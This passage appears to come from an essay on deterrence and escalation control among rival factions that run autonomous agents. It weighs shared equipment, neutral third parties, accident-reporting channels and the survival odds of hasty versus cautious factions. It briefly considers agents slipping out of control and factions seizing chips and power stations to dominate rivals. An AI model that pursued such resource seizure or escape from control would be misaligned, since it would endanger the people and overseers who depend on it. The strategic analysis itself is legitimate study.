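A and B could make the delay harder to escape by building it into equipment that both need. If they drew power from the same station, for instance, an attack that shut it down would also hurt the attacker. Sharing equipment requires less trust than relying on a promise, but either side could secretly build a second power supply or network link and then attack the shared one. Shared equipment would also give a third faction, C, a single target whose loss would cripple both.

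#### A third party

An outsider could run the relay and the boomerang protocol's register. The outsider would have to be neutral and hard to attack, and both A and B would have to depend on it for something. A company or state that supplied both with chips might qualify. It could punish a cheater by refusing to sell it chips for years, so it would not need to react at machine speed. That threat would not deter a faction that expected to seize the chip factories, or to win before it needed replacement chips.

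A third party could also run a channel for reporting accidents. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, based on a Cold War agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union notified each other about naval movements. The naval agreement slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. If B lost control of some agents, it could use the channel to tell A before A found them. But B could also report a real attack as an accident, so A would still need to check B's reports.

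### Whether delay helps the attacker

A pause can favour an aggressor that takes what it wants while staying below the level of escalation that triggers the pause. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that the measure of escalation should also count subtler forms of aggression, and that defenders should be free to respond proportionately. It adds that losing a skirmish is better than starting a wider war. This last point is reasonable for a country with forces in reserve, but not for a faction that would lose its only data centre in the skirmish.

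A one-sided delay is less open to the objection, because A can keep defending itself while B's attack is delayed. The measures also work better together. If A can survive the first strike, B gains less by breaking the pause.

The other worry is that cautious factions will lose to faster ones. Suppose a cautious faction survives 90% of real attacks. A hasty one survives 99% because it strikes first, but it also starts a war by mistake in 4% of false alarms, and half of those wars destroy it. With four false alarms for every real attack, the hasty faction has a 91% chance of surviving all five alarms, slightly better than the cautious one. With five false alarms, its chance falls to just under 90%, and with 99, to about 13%. Haste therefore helps a faction survive only where real attacks make up a large share of the alarms.

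This calculation leaves out what a faction can gain by winning. If a hasty faction takes over the chips and power stations of each rival it defeats, it may grow quickly enough to dominate cautious factions before a mistake destroys it. Financial firms already spend heavily to be a millionth of a second faster, although Budish, Lee and Shim consider this race wasteful for society.
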